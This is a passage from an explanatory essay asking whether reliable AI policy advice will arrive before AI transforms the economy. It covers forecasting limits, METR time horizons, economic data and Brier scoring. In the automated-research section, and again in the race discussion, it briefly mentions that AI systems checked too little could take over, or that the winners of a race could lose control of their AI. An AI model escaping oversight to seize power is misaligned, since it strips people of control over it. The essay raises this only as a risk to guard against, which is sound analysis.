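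| 100% | 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² | 0.30 |
| 0% | 0.7 × 1² + 0.3 × 0² | 0.70 |

The honest adviser has the same evidence as both parties but does better than either. On politically charged questions, removing bias could therefore improve advice a lot, even if AI had no special insight into society.

Gooen accepts that AI systems might earn a great deal of money as "idiot savants", brilliant at coding or finance but poor at judgement. Gooen also expects leaders to ignore much of the good advice they get, as they already ignore economists and prediction markets. Many bad decisions come from conflicts of interest or stubbornness, and often somebody has already recommended the right course.

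AI advice that is better than today's advisers can give is also not enough for problems that no human expert understands. A government deciding how to control AI systems more capable than its own experts could get better advice than any government before it and still make a fatal mistake.

### Automated research

Good advice tools might also arrive suddenly. According to Forethought, the main obstacle in 2024 was the quality of the underlying models, but by 2026 it was more often a lack of work on the tools themselves. As research is automated, AI systems with enough computing power can do more and more of that work, including running experiments and training specialised models. A field that has had a few small teams for years could then gain the equivalent of thousands of researchers within months. Forecasting tools would probably improve first, because forecasts can be checked against events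 and a visible record of success would attract users.

The same computing power could also produce more capable AI. Joe Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* describes a race between two feedback loops. In one, AI systems help build more capable AI systems. In the other, they help people make AI safe, forecast its risks and limit its development when necessary, which lets people use more capable systems safely. Automated research will bring good advice sooner relative to the dangers only if enough of that research goes into the second loop, and AI companies have commercial reasons to favour the first.

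People also need to check what automated researchers produce. The researcher Ajeya Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the published safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all rely increasingly on AI itself. Checking everything the AI systems do slows the work down, but checking less may give those systems the power to take over. Builders of advice tools would face a similar choice between working quickly and being sure of the results.

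Some of the data needed to train AI advisers can be collected only as fast as people produce it. Forethought suggests recording researchers' internal discussions and gathering expert judgements about which decisions were wise, so that developers can train on them later. A government that waited for automated research to become cheap could buy the engineering in a month, but it would not have ten years of records to train on.

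### Before transformation or before the irreversible decisions

Advice comes first if it becomes reliable before AI transforms the economy. It comes in time if officials are using it before they make a decision they can't reverse. Advice can therefore come in time for some decisions even if it doesn't come first.

Suppose AI transforms the economy in 2032, AI advice becomes reliable in 2034, and governments need two more years to start using it.

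| Decision | Year of decision | Is the advice in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to ban a new kind of AI weapon before it spreads | 2030 | No |
| How to retrain laid-off workers | 2031 | Late, but the government can still change the programme |
| Whether to give AI systems permanent legal rights | 2040 | Yes |

Even if governments were using reliable AI advice by 2031, a year before the transformation, it would come too late for the decision on weapons.

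The amount of time available is very uncertain. *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, a 2025 talk by the head of Elicit, a company that makes AI research tools, suggests there might be only 6 to 12 months between human-level AI and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Gooen's three years for building capable advisers and trust in them would be too long for that period, so governments would have to be using good tools before it began. Even a small head start matters when AI improves that quickly. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that developing a protective ability even a few months sooner could mean having it before the danger it protects against arrives.

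Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot", a period when AI can help greatly with safety but can't yet take power from humanity. AI might be able to help governments coordinate before it can do good safety research, so the period could begin earlier for some kinds of help than for others. Carlsmith doubts that the world can count on such a period happening or lasting long. Governments could try to extend it. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise a proposal by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues for roughly a decade of slower, more open AI development, which would be long enough even for Gooen's three years.

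In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Ben Goldhaber imagines advice arriving just in time to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors at an accelerating pace. The scenario requires that people trust their AI advisers, that the advisers deserve this trust because they reason well, and that their methods have enough in common for people to trust the reasoning of one another's advisers. If an intelligence explosion is dangerous, the advisers would warn everyone against it. Citizens would learn that people in other countries were reaching the same conclusion, and a large majority would demand a halt. Governments would also understand the risks of racing and of sabotaging each other's AI projects, and their advisers would help them design ways to verify an agreement.

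Whether shared advice could stop a race depends on what each country would gain by racing alone. Suppose a country values the outcome at 10 if both it and its rival hold back, at 4 if both race, and at 0 if only the rival races. If racing alone is worth 6, the country does better by holding back whenever it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. Trusted advisers could provide that confidence. If racing alone is worth 12, the country does better by racing no matter what its rival does, and a shared understanding of the situation won't stop it. The two governments would then need an agreement they could enforce.

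Advisers could also change what a country expects to gain from winning the race, by showing that the winner would probably lose control of its own AI. They would have to do this before the race ended. Goldhaber lists speed as one reason for doubt, because building trustworthy advisers may take much longer than building smarter AI.

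## The case that change will be slow and policy knowledge limited

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will transform economies over decades, as electricity did. So they think governments will have far more time than a race to superintelligence would allow. They also doubt that AI will ever be much better than trained people at predicting political events.

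Slow change would give AI advisers more time to become reliable before the economy is transformed. But if there is a low limit to what anyone can know about policy, governments may be waiting for a better adviser that will never exist.

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, meaning that it will spread and take effect as earlier technologies did. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that the word doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

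### From laboratory to economy

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing new AI methods, making products, and using those products. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrates this with software. The language model is the invention and the AI code editor is the product. Early users make simple apps with the editor, and software might eventually adapt to each user.

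Different factors limit the speed of each stage. Products take time to develop because mistakes in the real world can do serious harm. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to make them safer before collecting data in harder conditions. Tests can also mislead. A tool built by the software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made.

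New technology spreads slowly because people have to reorganise their work around it. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened the first central power station. The large gains came when owners rebuilt their factories around production lines, which also meant hiring and training workers differently. Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar gap between trying AI and depending on it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

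If this pattern holds, governments can often correct their mistakes as they go. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading. They could do this without an adviser who had foreseen the crash. This way of learning fails when the first accident is a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor also explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, so their estimate that change will take decades doesn't apply to a transformation driven by military AI.

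The delay may also be shorter for AI than it was for earlier technologies. Factory owners who adopted electricity had to work out how to rearrange their machines, but AI may be able to plan a firm's reorganisation and train its staff. It is less likely to speed up the settlement of a trade union dispute or the passage of a law.

### The forecasting prediction

Machines easily beat people at chess because human limits matter a great deal in the game. Narayanan and Kapoor think few real-world tasks are like this. They expect many tasks to have a high "irreducible error", meaning error due to chance in the events themselves, and they think people already perform close to that limit. They therefore predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when those humans work in teams with simple software. They admit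 that the prediction is imprecise, because it is unclear how much to allow for minor human failings such as poor calibration.

The Brier score makes the idea exact. Suppose that, on all the evidence anyone could collect today, a government has a probability *p* of losing the next election. A forecaster who states the probability *q* has an expected score of

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The first term is the irreducible error, and the second is the error the forecaster adds. If *p* is 70% and a good team says 60%, its expected score is 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22. A perfect forecaster would score 0.21, which is only 0.01 better. If most political questions are like this one, extra intelligence would improve forecasts very little.

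But the irreducible part depends on what evidence the forecaster has. Suppose an AI system reads every local newspaper and finds that elections like this one fall into two equally common types, one with a 95% chance of defeat and the other with a 45% chance. The average is still 70%, but a perfect forecaster who can tell the types apart has an expected score of about 0.15. People are near the limit only if they have already found most of the useful evidence. Some of what looks like chance may have a structure that nobody has modelled. Caltech's *Elections Are More Predictable than They Look* (2026) describes a statistical model that can simulate whole US congressional elections and reproduce the patterns in real ones.

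*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026) calls Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about AI forecasting a great test case and expects a decisive answer within two years. The prediction will look right if AI reaches the level of the best human forecasters and stays there. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that an AI system has since won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, for the first time. However, a single win doesn't show that AI will pull far ahead of the best humans.

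### Older doubts about policy knowledge

Scholars argued that policy questions resist expertise decades before language models existed. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), the design theorist Horst Rittel and the city planner Melvin Webber called such problems "wicked", meaning tricky rather than immoral. A chess problem is "tame" because everyone can agree that a move is checkmate. With a wicked problem, people can't agree on what the problem is without already favouring some solution. If one official blames street crime on too few police and another blames poverty, they will look for different evidence and judge success differently.

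A wicked problem also has no final test, because a solution keeps having new effects. A new motorway might shorten journeys for five years, then draw people out to distant suburbs, and then leave the city centre short of taxpayers. Planners could judge it differently at each stage. They also can't demolish the road and try again, because by then people have bought houses and firms have moved.

A more intelligent adviser would have to wait just as long for the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor add that learning more about economic policy will probably require experiments on people, and that societies should not let AI developers expand such experiments quickly. But many parts of what Rittel and Webber call a wicked problem can be tested. Their argument applies to whether New York's congestion charge was a good idea overall, but much less to whether it raised traffic speeds, which Cook and colleagues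 could estimate soon after it began.

The economist Robert Lucas found a different obstacle, which is that people change their behaviour when policy changes. Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) criticised economists who used relationships in past data to predict the effects of new policies. One of those relationships linked higher inflation to lower unemployment. As a simplified example, suppose unemployment follows the rule

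unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation),

with everything in per cent. For decades people have expected inflation of 2%. In years when it unexpectedly reached 4%, employers saw prices rising faster than wages and hired more workers, so unemployment fell to 4%. An adviser who studies these records recommends keeping inflation at 4% permanently. But people soon come to expect 4% and ask for higher wages, and unemployment returns to 5%. The government now has more inflation and no extra jobs.

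More data from the old period would have made the adviser more confident of the wrong answer. This is a serious problem for AI trained on historical records, especially when it advises on untried policies. Lucas thought prediction was still possible if economists modeled things that a change of policy leaves alone, such as people's preferences and the available technology, and worked out how people would respond. An adviser who did this could have predicted that the extra jobs would disappear.

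Charles Manski, another economist, argues that analysts report their results with too much certainty. *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011) gives the example of the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what proposed American laws would cost. In 2010 it predicted that health care reform would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years, and gave no range. Data alone rarely lead to a single number, so analysts add assumptions to get one, and stronger assumptions make the result less believable.

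Suppose half of a country's laid-off clerks choose to take a retraining course. Of those who take it, 60% find work, compared with 40% of the others. The ministry wants to know how many more would find work if all the clerks took the course than if none did. Nobody can observe how those who took it would have done without it, or how the others would have done with it. The share finding work could be anywhere from 30% to 80% if everyone took the course, and from 20% to 70% if nobody did.

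| What the analyst assumes | Effect of the course, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −40 to +60 |
| The course never costs anyone a job | 0 to +60 |
| Both groups would have done equally well with the course, and equally well without it | +20 |

The exact answer depends on the last assumption, which is doubtful because more motivated clerks may have been more likely to sign up. No adviser, however intelligent, could narrow the range using these figures alone. A good adviser could still suggest choosing participants by lottery, which would make the two groups similar on average and justify the assumption.

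Researchers can also reach different conclusions from identical data. In a 2022 study by Nate Breznau and colleagues, 73 teams used the same international survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. About six in ten of their conclusions rejected the idea and a quarter supported it. In the rest, the teams judged that the data could not test it. The estimated effects ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Each team had to make many small decisions, such as which countries to include and how to measure immigration, each with several defensible options. Breznau and colleagues recorded these decisions, but differences in them explained very little of the variation in the results.

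A government that commissions one such study sees only one of the many results that competent researchers might have produced. An AI adviser could run thousands of versions of the analysis and report how much the answers vary. The government would then know how uncertain the answer was, but it still might not know the effect of immigration. Bias may also explain part of the disagreement. In a later analysis of the same experiment, George Borjas and Breznau found that teams who favoured immigration tended to report more positive effects. An adviser without political loyalties could avoid that bias.

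The psychologist Philip Tetlock began studying expert forecasts after noticing in the 1980s that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 experts over roughly two decades and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). On average, the experts did little better than random guessing and worse than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue.

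Experts who explained the world through one big idea did worst, because they made new events fit it. Those who drew on many ideas and changed their minds more readily did better. Public debate gave experts little reason to improve, since confident stories attract attention and vague predictions are hard to prove wrong.

### How low the limit is

Tetlock's results, often cited as proof that politics is unpredictable, also show that the average expert was far less accurate than possible, since a simple rule did better. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers later found that forecasting skill varies between people and persists over time. In a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015, about 70% of the superforecasters in one year were still in the top group the next, far more than luck would explain.

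This supports Carl Shulman's reply to Rob Wiblin that such questions must be partly answerable, because some people answer them better than others. He adds in the same 80,000 Hours interview that people understand disease and the economy better than they did 200 years ago, and that AI will bring vastly more thinking to the same problems. Politicians may already have access to good experts but be unable to identify them.

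Recent AI progress is better evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction than average experts' mistakes are, because the prediction concerns trained forecasters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it too, but by less. On this subject, at least, the best general forecasters had not reached the limit of what could be predicted.

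Politics may be harder to forecast than technology. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews a scenario for 2026 that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote five years earlier. The scenario's technical forecasts held up, but most of its political and cultural ones did not. Technical progress often follows a steady trend that a forecaster can extend, while an election or a diplomatic crisis may depend on a few people's decisions. An adviser might therefore be much better at predicting what AI will be able to do in three years than how parliament will respond.

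An adviser can be well calibrated even if it can't be very accurate. In the retraining example, an honest adviser would report the range and explain which assumptions narrow it, which would be more useful than an unreliable exact figure. The ministry might then run a trial before paying for a national programme.

However, Recht (2026) argues in *The Unholy Methods of Soothsayers* that being able to predict the future does not mean understanding the world, and that this can be proved mathematically. If a third of retraining programmes raise earnings, an adviser who gives every programme a one-in-three chance of doing so is perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about any particular programme, but those forecasts would not help a minister choose between two programmes.

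New kinds of event are also hard to forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a well-founded probability needs either a record of similar events, which car insurers have, or a precise model, which poker players have. They think estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe rest on neither, and note that forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Even if an adviser earned a good record on elections and recessions, that record would be weak evidence that it could forecast the first economy in which machines do most of the work.

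Few governments consult trained teams of forecasters even on ordinary questions, because doing so is slow and expensive. According to Astral Codex Ten, a human team might need weeks and tens of thousands of dollars, while one AI forecast took five minutes and cost $8. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the limit, AI could still give most officials much better forecasts than they get today.

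### The authors' view in late 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor still expect slow change, but they now say more about what could prove them wrong. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) defended their framework "unless and until" there is a sudden break with the past. The main candidate for such a break is recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that makes AI better. Narayanan takes this possibility seriously but does not think any laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work.

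In their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 10, 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation called STABL. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of transformation will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. They also say institutions need serious reform. STABL will try to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, partly to provide early warning of AI's effects.

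Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected their papers. People who expect transformation before reliable policy advice base their argument on a similar gap. But Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles the work professionals do. If much of the economy's most valuable work is open-ended, the gap will delay the transformation as well as the advice.

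## How close AI is to transforming the economy

AI can do much more in late 2026 than its effect on the economy suggests. The best models complete about half of the programming tasks that would take a skilled person more than three working days. But about three quarters of American businesses don't use AI, and economists can barely detect its effect in productivity figures. The date of any transformation depends on how fast AI's abilities keep growing and how long their economic effects take to follow.

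### Longer tasks

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to do most of the tasks, and times them. It then has a model attempt the same tasks, fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than the model's working time, and a model usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

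In March 2025 the longest time horizon, meaning the length of task a model can handle, was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put it at up to 27 hours and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. If the trend continued, the best models would handle tasks of nearly seven working weeks by late 2027.

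The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours. According to Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for models, so the tenfold rise from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early growth less impressive than it looked, but it doesn't affect the recent growth.

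Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a new model, up from about five for the previous leader. Cotra then wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast had been much too cautious. But METR's November estimate was close to 24 hours, although METR was using harder tasks by then.

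These tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has complete instructions and a result that a program can score, and METR compares them to work that a new employee or a freelancer could do without knowing the project. Most jobs involve working with other people, using background knowledge and pursuing goals that no program can score, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do a day of an experienced professional's work. The November update added some tasks that require judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were weaker at these.

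### Research inside AI companies

AI companies use their own models more heavily than almost anyone else, so they show early how AI changes a workplace. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. OpenAI also announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

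People still chose what to work on. High-level planning was a tiny part of what the agents produced, and more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks needed human intervention. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports newer figures from OpenAI. Agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help, but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

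Results like these look modest compared with a 27-hour time horizon. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with records of how OpenAI's and Google's staff actually use AI. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated tasks were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's records and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Some of the gap may come from requests that nobody could have fulfilled, but a 33-fold gap seems too large for them to explain all of it. Well-specified tests are probably a good guide to how fast AI is improving but not to how much ordinary work it can take over.

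Even imperfect agents can speed up research. METR ran a pilot in which it randomly gave researchers either an older or a newer Claude model and asked them to make a training program run faster. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up (*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026). The pilot tested only one task, whose result is easy to measure.

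METR also spent 11 weeks looking for such a speed-up across a whole company. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

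If the central estimate is right, it matters a lot for the date of the first milestone. AI that speeds up AI research could make progress over the next few years faster than today's trends suggest. But it could also produce better models without changing much outside the laboratories for some time.

### Paid work elsewhere

Epoch AI, a research group, tested six recent models on tasks from its own daily work and had people grade the results. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Two Claude models reached the level of a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. This suggests that AI can replace some of the work a company contracts out before it can replace the staff who decide what to contract out.

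Freelance markets are a good place to look for such replacement, because clients can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of 49,610 freelancers on Upwork from 2021 to early 2026. Demand for the kinds of work most exposed to language models fell by about 7% after ChatGPT appeared. Education, work history and client ratings also became worse predictors of who got hired, while price became a better one. Other freelancers gained. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork, found that projects involving AI had larger budgets and more hours.

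Among larger employers, the effect is visible in hiring. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) measured each listed American company's exposure to AI agents by how closely its share price moved with their weekly use. After the release of a much more capable coding agent, companies one standard deviation more exposed had 4.73% lower growth in job postings over six months. The difference was concentrated in junior jobs. General AI use had no clear relation to hiring after the paper accounted for agents, which suggests that chatbots alone changed little.

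A share price is an indirect measure, since investors may have expected these companies to hire less for other reasons. But even if agents caused the whole effect, it would be far short of the loss of most office jobs.

### Growth, productivity and profits

So far AI has affected the economy mainly through the money companies spend on building it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman puts American spending on data centres and their equipment at about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year. In *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), Van Nieuwerburgh projects that spending will average about 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, which would be a larger share than the railway or electrification booms took.

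Little of this spending raises American output. Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what would have happened without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, data centre investment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but imported equipment accounted for about 1 percentage point of that, and imports don't add to GDP. The remaining gain was about 0.3%. Rising share prices also made households richer and more willing to spend, which brought the total gain to 0.6%.

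This is the effect of spending on AI, and would look much the same if companies built equally expensive data centres that nobody used. To transform the economy, AI has to make it more productive. Furman thinks this has begun but describes the signs as "debatable and not large".

American output per hour worked grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and has recently grown by about 2.2%. The Economic Innovation Group's *Understanding AI and Productivity* calculates that ten years at the higher rate would leave GDP per person 7% above where it would otherwise be. That would be a substantial gain, but the productivity yardstick requires growth of 6 to 10% a year, several times the recent rate. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) think most of the pickup reflects causes that came before generative AI spread.

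Part of the improvement in productivity may come from companies working their existing staff and machines harder. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes this effect. On that measure, productivity grew only 0.07% in the year to early 2026.

Surveys show that many businesses use AI, but most don't report any effect on profit. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) reports Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of American businesses use AI, up from roughly 17% in March. The share is above 60% among computing and publishing companies. McKinsey's surveys find much higher use, largely because they include more big companies. But its *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that only 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, no higher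 than in the previous survey.

### How ability runs ahead of effect

A model that succeeds half the time is often not good enough to use. Suppose, for illustration, that its chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* hours is

1 / (1 + *t*/27),

which gives the 50% success at 27 hours that METR measured. An employer who is satisfied with 80% can use the model for tasks of up to 6.75 hours. One who needs 99%, because mistakes are expensive, can use it only for tasks of about 16 minutes.

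Checking the AI's work also takes time. Suppose a task takes a person ten hours, somebody has to check the AI's attempt, and a person does the task from scratch if the attempt fails. The expected human time is then the checking time plus the chance of failure times ten hours.

| AI's chance of success | Human hours if checking takes 1 hour | Human hours if checking takes 5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 10 |
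| 80% | 3 | 7 |
| 95% | 1.5 | 5.5 |

When AI work is slow to check, a model that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person ten hours saves nothing. A more reliable model suddenly makes the same tasks worth automating. Many tasks could become worth automating at about the same time, so years of small economic effects are weak evidence that the effects will stay small.

The gain to the whole economy also depends on how many people use AI, how much of their work they use it for, and how much time it saves them. Suppose companies with a quarter of all workers use AI for a tenth of their work and do that part in 30% less time. Total working time would fall by 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.75%, which would be hard to see in national statistics. If every company used AI for half its work and did that half in 60% less time, total working time would fall by 30% and output per hour would rise by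 about 43%.

Work that AI can't do limits how much AI can raise output. If AI did half of a company's work instantly, the other half would still take as long as before, so the company could at most double its output. OpenAI expects the tasks in its own research that are hardest to automate to take up more of people's time and become the main obstacle. New equipment, training and reorganisation cause further delays, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor expect the transformation to take decades.

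### Forecasts of the first milestone

Several of the people closest to AI development expect very capable systems soon. The Free Press Journal (*'It's Soon'*, October 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence within two to three years, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Digg (*Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, November 2026) reports that Legg, another DeepMind founder, sees a 65% chance of a less demanding version before 2028.

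The AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's group, shortened its forecasts after METR's study of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. With such a system, an AI company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the best human team without AI. The forecast depends heavily on an estimate of acceleration that ranges from almost none to nearly threefold.

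All three forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, and its effects on the economy could come much later. The forecasters also work in or closely follow the AI industry, which gives them better information but may make them expect too much of AI.

A panel of outsiders gave much later dates for a broader milestone, when AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, assuming this happens this century.

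Those occupations include economists, policy analysts and political advisers. An AI that outperforms nearly all of them must already give better policy advice than governments usually get, so the panel's milestone can't come before good advice. If matching human advisers is enough, anyone who uses the milestone to date the transformation has settled by definition that good advice comes no later. The milestone could still come before fully reliable advice, which also requires someone to show that the advice is good. AI that can do most office work, but not an adviser's, could also transform the economy well before 2047.

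In a 2016 survey by the research group AI Impacts, machine learning researchers estimated when AI would reach both kinds of milestone (Grace and colleagues, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). Their median estimate was about ten years for good answers to factual questions that have no definite correct answer, such as how safe it is to see a chiropractor, and 45 years for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. But the survey question did not specify how good or reliable the answers had to be. Today's chatbots arguably qualify, but a finance ministry would need a much higher standard.

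### Uncertain dates and a likely order

The order of the two milestones can be fairly predictable even when forecasts are this far apart and both dates are very uncertain. Snow might make two trains on the same line hours late, but passengers could still be confident about which would arrive first.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that people expect reliable policy advice two years after the transformation. Each date follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of five years, and the correlation between them is *r*. The gap between the dates then has an average of two years and a standard deviation of

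√(5² + 5² − 2 × *r* × 5 × 5) = 5 × √(2(1 − *r*)).

Dividing the average gap by its standard deviation shows how many standard deviations it is from zero, and the normal distribution converts that into the chance that transformation comes first.

| Correlation between the dates | Standard deviation of the gap | Chance that transformation comes first | Chance that advice is more than five years behind |
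|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 years | 61% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 5.0 years | 66% | 27% |
| 0.9 | 2.2 years | 81% | 9% |

A high correlation between the date AI transforms the economy and the date it can give reliable policy advice makes it more certain which comes first, and makes a long wait for advice less likely. Some correlation is almost inevitable, because better chips and training methods would bring both dates forward, while a war or an international pause would push both back. The correlation won't be perfect, because slow reorganisation in companies delays only the transformation, and distrust among officials delays only the use of advice.

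The 81% depends on the assumption that reliable advice comes, on average, two years after AI transforms the economy. If people instead expected advice to come two years before, the same correlation would make it 81% likely that advice came first. Knowing whether AI will transform the economy in 2030 or 2050 would therefore do little to show which comes first. Evidence about how far AI's skill at giving advice trails its skill at other work would help much more.

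## How well AI forecasts events

Forecasting is the easiest part of policy advice to measure, because researchers can check forecasts against what happened. On the questions they have used so far, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters. But most of these questions are about the next few months, and a government also needs to know what would happen if it acted differently.

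### Scoring a forecast

Researchers usually score forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an adviser tells a city that a court has an 80% chance of upholding its congestion charge, that bus fares have a 30% chance of rising this year, and that a certain bridge has a 10% chance of closing. The court upholds the charge, fares rise and the bridge stays open. The adviser's score is

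((1 − 0.8)² + (1 − 0.3)² + (0 − 0.1)²) / 3 = (0.04 + 0.49 + 0.01) / 3 = 0.18.

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The mistake about fares accounts for nine tenths of the adviser's total error, because squaring gives large errors much more weight than small ones.

The score also depends on how hard the questions are. Anyone can get close to 0 by forecasting that the sun will rise, so a Brier score means little without other forecasters' scores on similar questions for comparison.

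### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, the best-known comparison of AI systems with superforecasters. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that a new round of 500 yes-or-no questions begins every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes from data such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of political violence. One was whether the Philippines would have more riots than usual in a particular month. The other half are market questions, which come from forecasting websites and from prediction markets, where people bet on events. One was whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by the end of September 2025. The two halves count equally towards the overall score.

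Forecasters in different rounds answer different questions, so the institute adjusts their scores for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the market's own Brier score. In this invented example, both events happen:

| Question | Market's forecast | Adviser's forecast | Market's score | Adviser's score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 97% | 90% | 0.001 | 0.010 | +0.009 |
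| Hard | 55% | 60% | 0.203 | 0.160 | −0.043 |

The adviser's raw score is much worse on the hard question, but the adjusted scores show that the adviser beat the market on that question and lost to it on the easy one. Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute uses a statistical model to jointly estimate each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill.

### How AI caught up

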